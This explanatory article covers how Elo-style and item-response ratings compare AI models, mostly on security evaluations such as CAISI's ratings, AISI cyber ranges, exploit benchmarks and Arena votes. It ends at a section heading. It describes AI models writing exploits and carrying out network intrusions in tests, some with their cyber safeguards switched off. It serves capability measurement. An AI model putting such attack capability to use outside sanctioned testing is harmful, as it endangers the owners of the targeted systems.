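# Elo-style ratings for comparing AI models on security tasks, and what rating gaps mean

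## What does an Elo-style rating say about an AI model?

An Elo-style rating is a number given to a competitor, and the gap between two competitors' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Chess organisations have used such ratings since 1960, and evaluators now give them to AI models too. In cybersecurity, the models earn points by attacking software and computer networks in tests.

In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to then. CAISI (2026) rated the model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, each with a 95% confidence interval of 28 points either way. These ratings don't mean that DeepSeek's model is a little under two thirds as good, even though 800 is a little under two thirds of 1260. The 460-point gap also doesn't measure hacking skill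 alone, because it combines results from tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The difference between the models varied widely across these tests. They scored three percentage points apart on one of the mathematics tests, while CAISI estimated from a subset of DeepSeek's results that they were 39 percentage points apart on the cybersecurity test.

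### From points to chances

Everything on the scale follows from one formula. Take a competitor's rating, subtract the opponent's, and call the result the gap. Then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger side's expected score is 76%. The weaker side has a gap of −200 and an expected score of 24%. In chess a draw counts as half a win, so an expected score of 75% could mean three wins in four games or two wins and two draws. Most tests of AI models have no draws because the model either solves the task or fails, so the expected score is its chance of success.

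| Gap in points | Expected score | Odds | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 57% | 1.3 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 | 2.30 |

The third column gives the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75% chance is odds of 3. Odds are the natural unit here because adding the same number of points always multiplies them by the same factor, about 3.2 for 200 points and 10 for 400. The effect on percentages varies. A competitor 400 points ahead of its opponent has an expected score of 91%, and another 400 points raise that only to 99%, although the odds again grow tenfold, from 10 to 100.

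CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation equates 200 points with a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task, while its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, equates 400 points with a tenfold increase. These figures are consistent, because a tenfold increase over 400 points means a 3.16-fold increase over 200, which the DeepSeek evaluation rounds to three.

The last column holds the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians usually do their fitting in logits because taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. One logit equals about 174 Elo points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). An evaluator can convert a model's estimated strength from logits to an Elo rating by multiplying by 174 and adding a constant to bring the numbers into a familiar range.

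### Why only differences count

The zero point of an Elo-style scale is arbitrary. Adding 1000 points to every rating changes no predictions, because the formula uses only the gap between two ratings. A rating of 1260 is therefore informative only when compared with another rating, and a rating of zero does not mean zero ability.

The familiar range of ratings comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system for the US Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The world federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. The US federation wanted its average club player to be rated about 1500, and Elo suggested a spread on which a 200-point advantage would give an expected score of about 75%. Elo used a normal curve, while the formula above uses a logistic one, but the choice hardly affects the result. For a 160-point advantage, his method gives 71.4% and the formula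 gives 71.5%.

Ratings from separate lists can't be compared directly, because each list has its own anchor and its own pool of competitors. In April 2018, the chess player Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 from FIDE and 2473 from the US federation, a 107-point gap that came from the lists rather than from any difference in her strength.

The same problem exists with AI models, and it is larger. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 1,558 Elo on GDPval-AA v2, which compares models head to head on tasks from finance, law, healthcare and other professions. It is meaningless to compare that rating with CAISI's rating for GPT-5.5, which is some 300 points lower, because the opponents, the tasks and the anchor all differ. Even two charts from one evaluator may not share a scale. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted one statistical model for overall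 capability and a separate one for cyber capability. A rating gap is properly the difference in points between two models rated in the same fit.

### Two kinds of opponent

Some AI ratings, much like chess ratings, are based on matches between two competitors. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. Each choice counts as a win for one model and a loss for the other, and the ratings are calculated from many such choices.

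In CAISI's ratings, a model's opponent is a task. Each task has its own difficulty rating, and a model wins by solving the task. The table above still applies, but the gap is now between the model's rating and the task's. A model rated 200 points above a task should solve it about 76% of the time, and a model with the same rating as the task should solve it half the time.

That one formula can serve both purposes is no coincidence. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, set the two models side by side. For a contest between competitors, statisticians use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B is

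1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

with strengths in logits. For a test, the simplest model in item response theory (the family of methods that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together) replaces the strength of B with the difficulty of the question. Nothing else in the formula changes. Statisticians call this the Rasch model or the one-parameter model, and it is the one that CAISI fits.

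A rating gap means something different for AI models than for chess players. In chess, a 460-point advantage means an expected score of about 93% against the opponent. CAISI's gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on the same task are about fourteen times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two models did not play each other, so there were no wins between them to count.

Both uses also assume that one number per model is enough. Truong and Koyejo warn that benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, are rarely uniform enough for that. Two models with the same average may be good at different things, one at reasoning and the other at recalling facts, and a single number cannot represent that difference. The warning applies most to overall ratings such as the 800 and the 1260, which span five fields. A rating built only from security tasks covers a narrower subject, though security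 tasks also vary.

### The security tasks

Most of the individual tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, a format that human hackers use for training and competition. The organiser hides a string of text, the "flag", in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the solver must recover it. The answer is either right or wrong, which suits a rating model built on success and failure. CAISI's collection, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. The British AI Security Institute grades its tasks by level, from non-expert to expert. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that, according to the institute, no model could solve the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute tested a year later, solved 73% of them.

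In exploit development, the model starts from a known flaw and has to write an exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It gets some credit for reaching the faulty code or crashing the program, more for reading and writing memory at will, and the most for arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target.

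A CTF task tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, evaluators build simulated networks called cyber ranges. The best-known range is The Last Ones, which *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The range has no active defenders, and its designers built in a route to the goal.

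The newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no planted route. The two OpenAI models in the title, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test was still easier than it should have been. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security staff were responding to the attack, and that a misconfigured router let a model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

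The Elo formula never produces a chance of exactly 0% or 100%, so if one model always solves a range and another never does, the result is compatible with any sufficiently large rating gap. The range shows which model ranks higher, but an evaluator needs tasks of intermediate difficulty to work out how many points separate the two.

### Public and private tests, open and closed models

Anyone can look up the tasks in a public benchmark. This makes the results easy to check, but the tasks or their solutions may end up in a model's training data. Evaluators therefore keep some benchmarks private, such as CAISI's PortBench, in which a model must rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. Other tests are semi-private, which means a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. One version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, is semi-private. The two main cyber benchmarks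 in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, CTF-Archive and ExploitBench, are public.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run it on their own machines. GPT-5.5 is closed-weight, and outsiders can reach it only through a service that its developer controls. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safety guardrails and share copies freely. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes the British institute as calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer can change or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

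### The evaluators

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the ratings discussed here appeared under the old name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate includes testing American and foreign systems for risks to national security, including cybersecurity, and assessing the state of international competition. The office is small for that mandate. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

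In the same report, the AP found that the center had no permanent head and was no longer publishing its research. The AP also cited critics who fear political influence over the center's findings, now that officials there have been told to report informally to a White House office. NIST has still announced, under the center's new name, a set of practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, but the series of ratings may not continue.

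The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's testing body, and built the cyber ranges described above. It worked with CAISI on the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That assessment places models on a scale where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in odds. AISI also measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take human experts. By May 2026, AISI's tasks were becoming too easy to measure some models' time horizons. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two models had near-perfect success rates on the longest tasks in the suite.

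Epoch AI, a non-governmental research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into its own capability index.

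## How are ratings built from head-to-head comparisons?

In chess, a player's rating moves after each result by a simple rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected score comes from the formula in the previous section. The organiser chooses K, which sets how far a single result can move a rating.

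Suppose a model rated 1600 is compared with one rated 1400, and K is 32. The stronger model's expected score is 0.76. If it loses, its rating changes by 32 × (0 − 0.76), a drop of about 24 points to 1576, and the weaker model's rating rises by the same amount to 1424. If it wins, each rating changes by only about 8 points, because a win was the likely result.

This rule is flawed because the final ratings depend on the order of the matches. If two new models, A and B, both start at 1000 and each win ten of their twenty matches against each other, they should finish level. But if A wins the first ten and B wins the last ten, then with K at 32, B finishes about 130 points ahead. A's early wins open a gap of about 220 points, and by then A would gain few points from another win but loses many from a defeat. If B wins the first ten instead, A finishes about 130 points ahead with the same record.

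A smaller K makes the order of matches matter less. With K at 4, the same twenty matches leave B only about 4 points ahead. But ratings also move more slowly. Ten straight wins open a gap of just 38 points, so a new model far stronger than the rest would need many matches to reach its proper rating.

Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, because they improve and decline. But many of the AI models that people compare online are fixed versions, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes. For these models, a win in March is as good a guide to strength as a win in June, so it is better to drop the running update and fit all the results together. This reasoning fails if a developer changes a closed model without changing its name.

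### Fitting all the results at once

To estimate the strengths in the Bradley-Terry model, a statistician looks for the values that make the observed results most probable. If A beats B in 70 matches out of 100, and p is A's chance of winning a match, the probability of that record is proportional to

p^70 × (1 − p)^30

This quantity is called the likelihood. It is highest when p is 0.7, which means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85, and multiplying by 174 gives a gap of 147 Elo points.

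With more competitors, the likelihood is the product of one such term for every pair that has met, and a computer searches for the strengths that maximize it. The order of the matches has no effect, because a product is the same in any order. There is also no K to choose.

If B beats a third model, C, in 70 matches out of 100, that gap is also 147 points, so the fit puts A 294 points above C. A's predicted odds against C are 2.33 × 2.33, or about 5.4, which is a win rate of about 84%, even though A and C have never been compared directly. Such predictions are very useful when an evaluator has hundreds of models and most pairs have few matches or none, but they assume that odds multiply in this way, which can be wrong.

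### When one number per model is not enough

Suppose A and C then play 100 matches and win 50 each. No three ratings can reproduce all three results, so the fitted ratings are a compromise, with A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Predicted before A met C | Predicted after A met C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| B against C | 70% | 70% | 57% |
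| A against C | 50% | 84% | 63% |

The win rates predicted by the new ratings are off by about 13 percentage points for every pair. Chance doesn't explain this well, because the standard error of a win rate over 100 matches is only about 5 percentage points.

Results like these are intransitive, meaning that A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, but A does not tend to beat C. The extreme case is rock-paper-scissors. If C beat A in 70 matches out of 100, each model would have 100 wins from 200 matches, and the fit would give all three the same rating. It would then predict an even contest for every pair, though none is even. An evaluator could not detect this from the published ratings and would have to compare the predicted and actual win rates for each pair.

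### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The largest set of head-to-head ratings for AI models comes from Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original method. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Between April 2023 and January 2024, it gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

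Arena first published Elo scores, then switched to Bradley-Terry strengths because they are better statistical estimates. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which Arena anchored the scale by fixing the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114 points.

The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. Arena counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win, as in chess. Discarding ties instead would change the gap. If a model has 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, counting ties as half a win gives it a score of 60% and a lead of 70 points. Discarding them gives it 40 wins out of 60 and a lead of 120 points.

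Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others. Its 2024 method favoured pairs for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. To stop those pairs from dominating the fit, Arena divides each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, so if one pair appears three times as often as another, each of its votes counts a third as much.

Voters also tend to like long answers with a lot of formatting. Arena can adjust for this by adding terms to the formula that account for differences in length and in the use of headings, lists and bold text. The fit then estimates how many points style is worth, and the remaining gap between two models still measures what people prefer, but at equal style.

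Chiang and colleagues tested two methods for calculating confidence intervals and chose "sandwich" standard errors, which gave narrower intervals in large samples. Ordinary standard errors rely on the Bradley-Terry formula being correct. The sandwich method also uses the scatter of the votes around the predictions, so the intervals remain valid in large samples even if the formula is only approximate. However, they describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting ratings. In the example above, thousands more matches would shrink the interval around the 47-point gap between A and B, but the gap would still predict the wrong win rate.

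Arena uses the intervals to rank models cautiously. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place.

The September 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* keeps the reweighting and requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. A public model's chance of appearing in a battle now increases with its score as well as the score's uncertainty, partly to give visitors better answers.

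### What the votes measure

A rating gap on Arena depends on who votes and what they ask. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley re-judge a sample of battles, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

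This can change a gap considerably. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles, which is a gap of about 250 Elo points. One of the experts preferred it in 89%, which is a gap of about 370.

The prompts matter even more. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, this time with another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating gaps of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. Thirty prompts are too few to measure either gap precisely, but a rating that pools the two topics is clearly a poor measure of programming ability.

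*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticizes pooled rankings for treating all users as if they had the same preferences. If half the voters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the two models get equal ratings, although no voter considers them equal.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known criticism of Arena. It combines records of two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Its main finding is that a few large developers privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and could choose to publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in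 too few battles.

Testing many versions can raise a score by luck alone, because every score contains some random error and the highest of many is likely to be one whose error was favourable. The size of this effect became the main point of dispute. Arena's technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, disputes a simulation in the paper that showed a gain of 100 points from testing 20 versions. Arena objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve and that the result depends entirely on the curve's width. Using its own data, Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

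A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for pure luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good versions would on average be rated about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high. For picking the best of 20 versions to add 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of more than 50 points. That is far more than the noise at 3,000 votes, so the versions would have to differ in how much voters like them.

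Arena thinks it is good for developers to find their best version this way. But the version voters prefer may not be the most capable or the one released to the public. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. The software developer Simon Willison found Arena's first reply to the paper disappointing because it didn't address developers' ability to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

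The two sides also disagreed about how much data open models receive. Each battle gives a developer prompts and votes to learn from, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% in total.

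To show that Arena data is valuable, Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of it. Raising its share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They argue that retiring models can break the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, which could affect the ratings themselves. A retired model's rating comes from old battles, with the prompts and opponents of that time, but the fit treats those votes as equivalent to recent ones.

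LMArena has accepted some of the criticism. Under its September 2025 policy, it keeps a public list of retired models and marks a score as preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes. Developers may still test several versions, with no fixed limit, and LMArena shares the results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked it to cap the number of versions and publish every score.

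### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on individual votes. Checking every possible group of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model. In a historical set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes changed which model ranked first.

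The top two models were both versions of GPT-4. Each of the two removed votes was a loss by one of them to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on the ratings because the fit gives the favourite a very high chance of winning.

The result is less alarming for rating gaps than for ranks. For a model with 2,000 votes, removing two such losses would raise its rating by roughly one point. The two GPT-4 versions must therefore have been almost level, so swapping them changes very little. Basketball rankings are similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. The most robust rankings came from MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader.

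Dishonest votes are a different problem. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the Arena ranking.

### Contests between attackers and defenders

In an attack-and-defence CTF, a head-to-head security contest, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each tries to break into the other's machine while repairing its own. In principle, an evaluator could rate models from such matches as a chess federation rates players.

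In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 of these matches, each 15 minutes long, on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team used two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack and one to defend. A team earned 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user of the machine could read, 200 for one that required full control, and up to 200 for keeping its own services running.

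Twelve matches ended in draws, most often because neither team captured anything and both kept their services running. Of the eleven that had a winner, only three were won by capturing flags.

The study compared attack with defence, so it produced no model ratings. Its results still show how a rating from a few matches could mislead. The second team won nine of the eleven decided matches. With each draw counted as half a win, its score was 65%, which corresponds to a 109-point lead over an opponent running the same model. A nine-to-two split, or a more uneven one, would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The setup may also have favoured one side, because the researchers did not randomise the order of the agents.

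A related team, many of them at the company Alias Robotics, then included such contests in a larger collection of security tests, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025). They built ten machines, from very easy to very hard, and ran a 20-minute match on each. The flags were again worth 100 and 200 points. Every minute, an automatic check added 13 points if a team's service worked, and subtracted 5 if it had failed or 10 if a flag was missing or altered. A team that never attacked could earn about 260 points by keeping its service working, nearly as much as the 300 for capturing both flags.

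The company's own model, alias1, played every match:

| Opponent of alias1 | Wins for alias1 | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues reported these counts and the points totals but no Elo-style ratings, which can be calculated from the counts. If ties count as half a win, GPT-5 would be 70 points above alias1, and Claude Sonnet 4 would be 35 points below it. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 would then be 105 points, although those two never met. With ten matches per pair, the 95% margin of error on that gap is more than 200 points either way, so the matches don't establish which of the two is stronger.

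The team also matched complete products against each other on two of the easiest machines. It reported that alias1, running in the company's own agent software, scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best product. But the figure for alias1 combines its best scores from four matches, while each rival played only one match, against alias1. Singh and colleagues criticised the same advantage on Arena, where a developer could choose the best of several scores.

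### Separate ratings for attack and defence

A single rating from these contests would mix two skills, because a team can win by breaking into the other machine or by keeping its own service running. The points system determines how much each skill counts. Points for uptime are irrelevant if an evaluator wants to know how dangerous a model is when an attacker uses it.

One solution is to give each model separate attack and defence strengths. The chance that A breaks into B's machine then depends on A's attack strength minus B's defence strength, and each match gives two results instead of one. The formula is still Bradley-Terry's, but the ratings now distinguish a model that attacks well and defends badly from one that is average at both.

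The evaluator must still decide what counts as a successful defence. Among the 46 teams in the study by Balassone and colleagues, 28.3% of attackers got into the opposing machine and 54.3% of defenders repaired at least one flaw, which puts defence about 190 points ahead on the Elo scale. But some repairs broke the service, and only 23.9% of defenders repaired a flaw while keeping everything running. Only 15.2% did so and also suffered no intrusion, and by that strictest definition attack is about 140 points ahead. Only the first of these differences was statistically significant.

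Even two ratings per model may be too few. The attackers got in on half their attempts against machines with command injection flaws, where a program can be tricked into running an attacker's commands. They failed in all four attempts against flaws in database queries. These samples are small, but they suggest how intransitive results could arise. A might beat B because B repairs command injection badly, B might beat C for some other reason, and C might beat A because C repairs the flaws that A is good at exploiting.

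### Why votes are weak evidence about exploits

Arena's method could produce a security leaderboard if people voted on answers to security questions, but the votes would show which answers people liked. An exploit can look convincing and fail because one memory address is wrong. To check this, a voter would have to set up the vulnerable software and run the exploit. The Berkeley students' checks suggest that ordinary voters miss simpler errors than that. A model that refuses to write the exploit would probably lose the vote too, which would be evidence about its safety training rather than its skill.

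Chiang and colleagues warn that Arena's users are probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, and that their prompts may not represent specialised fields. The same caution applies to Kimi K3's place on Arena's coding leaderboard, which is based on votes rather than attacks on a test system.

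## How are ratings built from security tasks that models solve or fail?

CAISI labels its ratings "IRT-estimated Elo". Each model attempts a list of tasks, and the results form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each task. Each cell holds a 1 if the model solved the task and a 0 if it failed. A statistical fit based on item response theory (IRT) then estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task.

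The one-parameter model (1PL) connects the two:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function written out on the right. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits, and one logit is about 174 Elo points. If a model's ability is 2 logits (about 347 Elo points) above a task's difficulty, the model should solve the task 88% of the time.

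### Tasks as opponents

Replacing δ with a rival's strength gives the Bradley-Terry formula, so the fitting method from the previous section works unchanged.

The rating gap between two models, A and B, also gives their head-to-head odds on a task that exactly one of them solves. The chance that A solves the task and B fails is p_A × (1 − p_B), and the chance of the reverse is p_B × (1 − p_A). The first divided by the second is A's odds of success divided by B's. Each model's odds are e^(θ − δ), so the difficulty δ cancels and leaves e^(θ_A − θ_B), which is the Bradley-Terry odds that A beats B.

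GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points. If the 1PL model is right, and the two models' results on a task are independent once its difficulty is known, then GPT-5.5 should be the solver for about 93% of the tasks that only one of them solves, whether those tasks are easy or hard.

### A worked example

Suppose three tasks have known difficulties of 600, 800 and 1000 points, and a model solves the first two but fails the third. An evaluator can try different ratings for the model and calculate how probable each one makes these results.

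| Trial rating | Chance on 600 task | Chance on 800 task | Chance on 1000 task | Expected number solved | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 76% | 50% | 24% | 1.50 | 29% |
| 946 | 88% | 70% | 42% | 2.00 | 35% |
| 1000 | 91% | 76% | 50% | 2.17 | 35% |
| 1100 | 95% | 85% | 64% | 2.44 | 29% |

The best-fitting rating is about 946, which fits slightly better than 1000 before rounding. At 946, the expected number of solved tasks equals the actual number, which is two out of three. These numbers match at the best-fitting rating in any unweighted 1PL fit. This resembles the chess rule, which changes a rating in proportion to the actual score minus the expected score. At 946 that difference is zero over the three tasks, so the rating would not change.

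Three tasks are far too few for a useful rating, and the margin of error here is several hundred points. If the model had solved all three, no rating would fit best, because a higher rating would always make that result more probable.

### Which tasks, or only how many?

If all the models take the same tasks and each task has the same weight, a 1PL rating depends only on how many tasks a model solved, although IRT is often described as also taking account of which ones. Any model that solves two of the three tasks above gets a rating of 946, even if it fails the easiest one.

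| Solved | Failed | Probability at a rating of 946 | Best-fitting rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 800 | 1000 | 35% | 946 |
| 600 and 1000 | 800 | 11% | 946 |
| 800 and 1000 | 600 | 4% | 946 |

Tasks rated 800 and 1000 are 200 points apart, so any model's odds of solving the easier one are 3.16 times its odds of solving the harder one. Whatever the model's rating, solving only the easier task is therefore 3.16 times as probable as solving only the harder one. If the evaluator plots the probability of each result against the model's rating, one curve is 3.16 times as high as the other throughout, so both peak at the same rating.

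Statisticians call the number of tasks solved a "sufficient statistic" because it contains all the information in the data about a model's ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, lists this among the properties that make the 1PL model special.

The pattern of successes still helps check whether the 1PL model fits the data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* calls it surprising when an AI model fails easy items but passes much harder ones, even if its total score is ordinary. In a security test, the cause might be a refusal or a broken tool, which the rating would not reveal.

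Difficulty matters when models take different tasks. Suppose a second model attempts three tasks rated 1000, 1200 and 1400 and also solves two. Its rating is 1346, 400 points higher than the first model's, even though both solved two out of three. Adjusting for difficulty is the method's main advantage over a simple percentage, since evaluators rarely run every model on every task.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know the difficulties in advance, so the fit estimates them from the same grid. It sets each task's difficulty so that the expected number of models that solve the task equals the actual number. In a fit with only four models, rated 1260, 999, 800 and 749, a task that the top two solve and the bottom two fail would have a difficulty of about 941. A task that every model solves, or that none does, doesn't help estimate the gaps between the models.

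### What the weights do

When tasks have different weights, a model's rating depends on the weighted total of the tasks it solves rather than the number solved. If the 1000-point task in the example counts double, a model that solves the 600 and 800 tasks gets 856, while one that solves the 600 and 1000 tasks gets 1080. The 224-point difference comes entirely from the evaluator's decision to count the 1000-point task twice. If the 600-point task counted double instead, the ratings would favour models that solved the easiest task.

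In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave five domains equal weight, and gave each benchmark equal weight within its domain. This keeps benchmarks with many tasks from dominating the rating, but it also makes single questions in short benchmarks count for more. In the published results, OTIS-AIME is one of three mathematics tests and has only 30 questions, while CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber test and has 285 tasks. If the fit used only the published results, one OTIS-AIME question would weigh about as much as three CTF tasks.

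### CAISI's ratings of May 2026

The DeepSeek evaluation fitted ratings for 35 models using 16 benchmarks. For four models, CAISI published the ratings and the scores on nine of these benchmarks. The table below shows the average scores within each domain.

| Model | Cyber | Software | Science | Abstract reasoning | Mathematics | Rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 80% | 88% | 79% | 98% | 1260 ± 28 |
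| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 70% | 82% | 63% | 94% | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (imputed) | 59% | 82% | 46% | 96% | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | 57% | 81% | no result | 92% | 749 ± 46 |

These ratings measure general capability, and cyber tasks make up only a fifth of the weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini have the same cyber score, so the 51-point gap between their ratings can't come from cyber tasks.

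DeepSeek's model is rated 199 points below Opus 4.6, although it beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, all in science or mathematics. Its leads on those tests were at most five percentage points. Opus 4.6 led by 14 percentage points on the cyber test, 16 on PortBench and 17 on the abstract puzzles, and these results count for much more because the domains are weighted equally.

A plain average can misrank models when one is missing a score, as GPT-5.4 mini is. Technical problems affected its run on the abstract puzzles, and it has no published score there. It averages 65% over the other four domains, compared with DeepSeek's 63% over all five, but DeepSeek's average includes the puzzles, which are hard. On the four domains where both have scores, DeepSeek leads 67% to 65%, and the fitted ratings also place it higher. The missing domain may also be why GPT-5.4 mini has the widest interval.

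CAISI says it chose the 1PL model for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance", but gives no figures for how well it predicts. The formula doesn't account for guessing. It lets a weak model's chance of success fall towards zero, but a model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time. This affects GPQA-Diamond, one of the two science tests, which is multiple choice. CTF tasks fit the formula better in this respect, because no model can guess a long hidden string.

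### A cyber score from part of a test

DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on the cyber test is an estimate rather than a count of solved tasks. CAISI ran the model on a subset of the 285 tasks and used item response theory (IRT), a statistical model, to estimate the missing part of the score.

When a model has attempted only some of the tasks in a test, evaluators usually estimate its ability from those tasks, then calculate its chance of success on each of the others, whose difficulties are known from other models' results. A model rated 946 would get credit for 0.57 of a success on an unattempted task rated 900. Adding these fractions to the number of tasks the model solved gives an estimated score for the full test.

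CAISI doesn't say how many tasks DeepSeek's model attempted, or whether it estimated the model's ability from cyber tasks alone or from all five domains. Using all five would overstate the cyber score of a model that is weaker at hacking than at other subjects. Either way, the imputed tasks add no evidence about the model, because their results are calculated from the tasks it was already scored on.

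### The cyber-only ratings of July 2026

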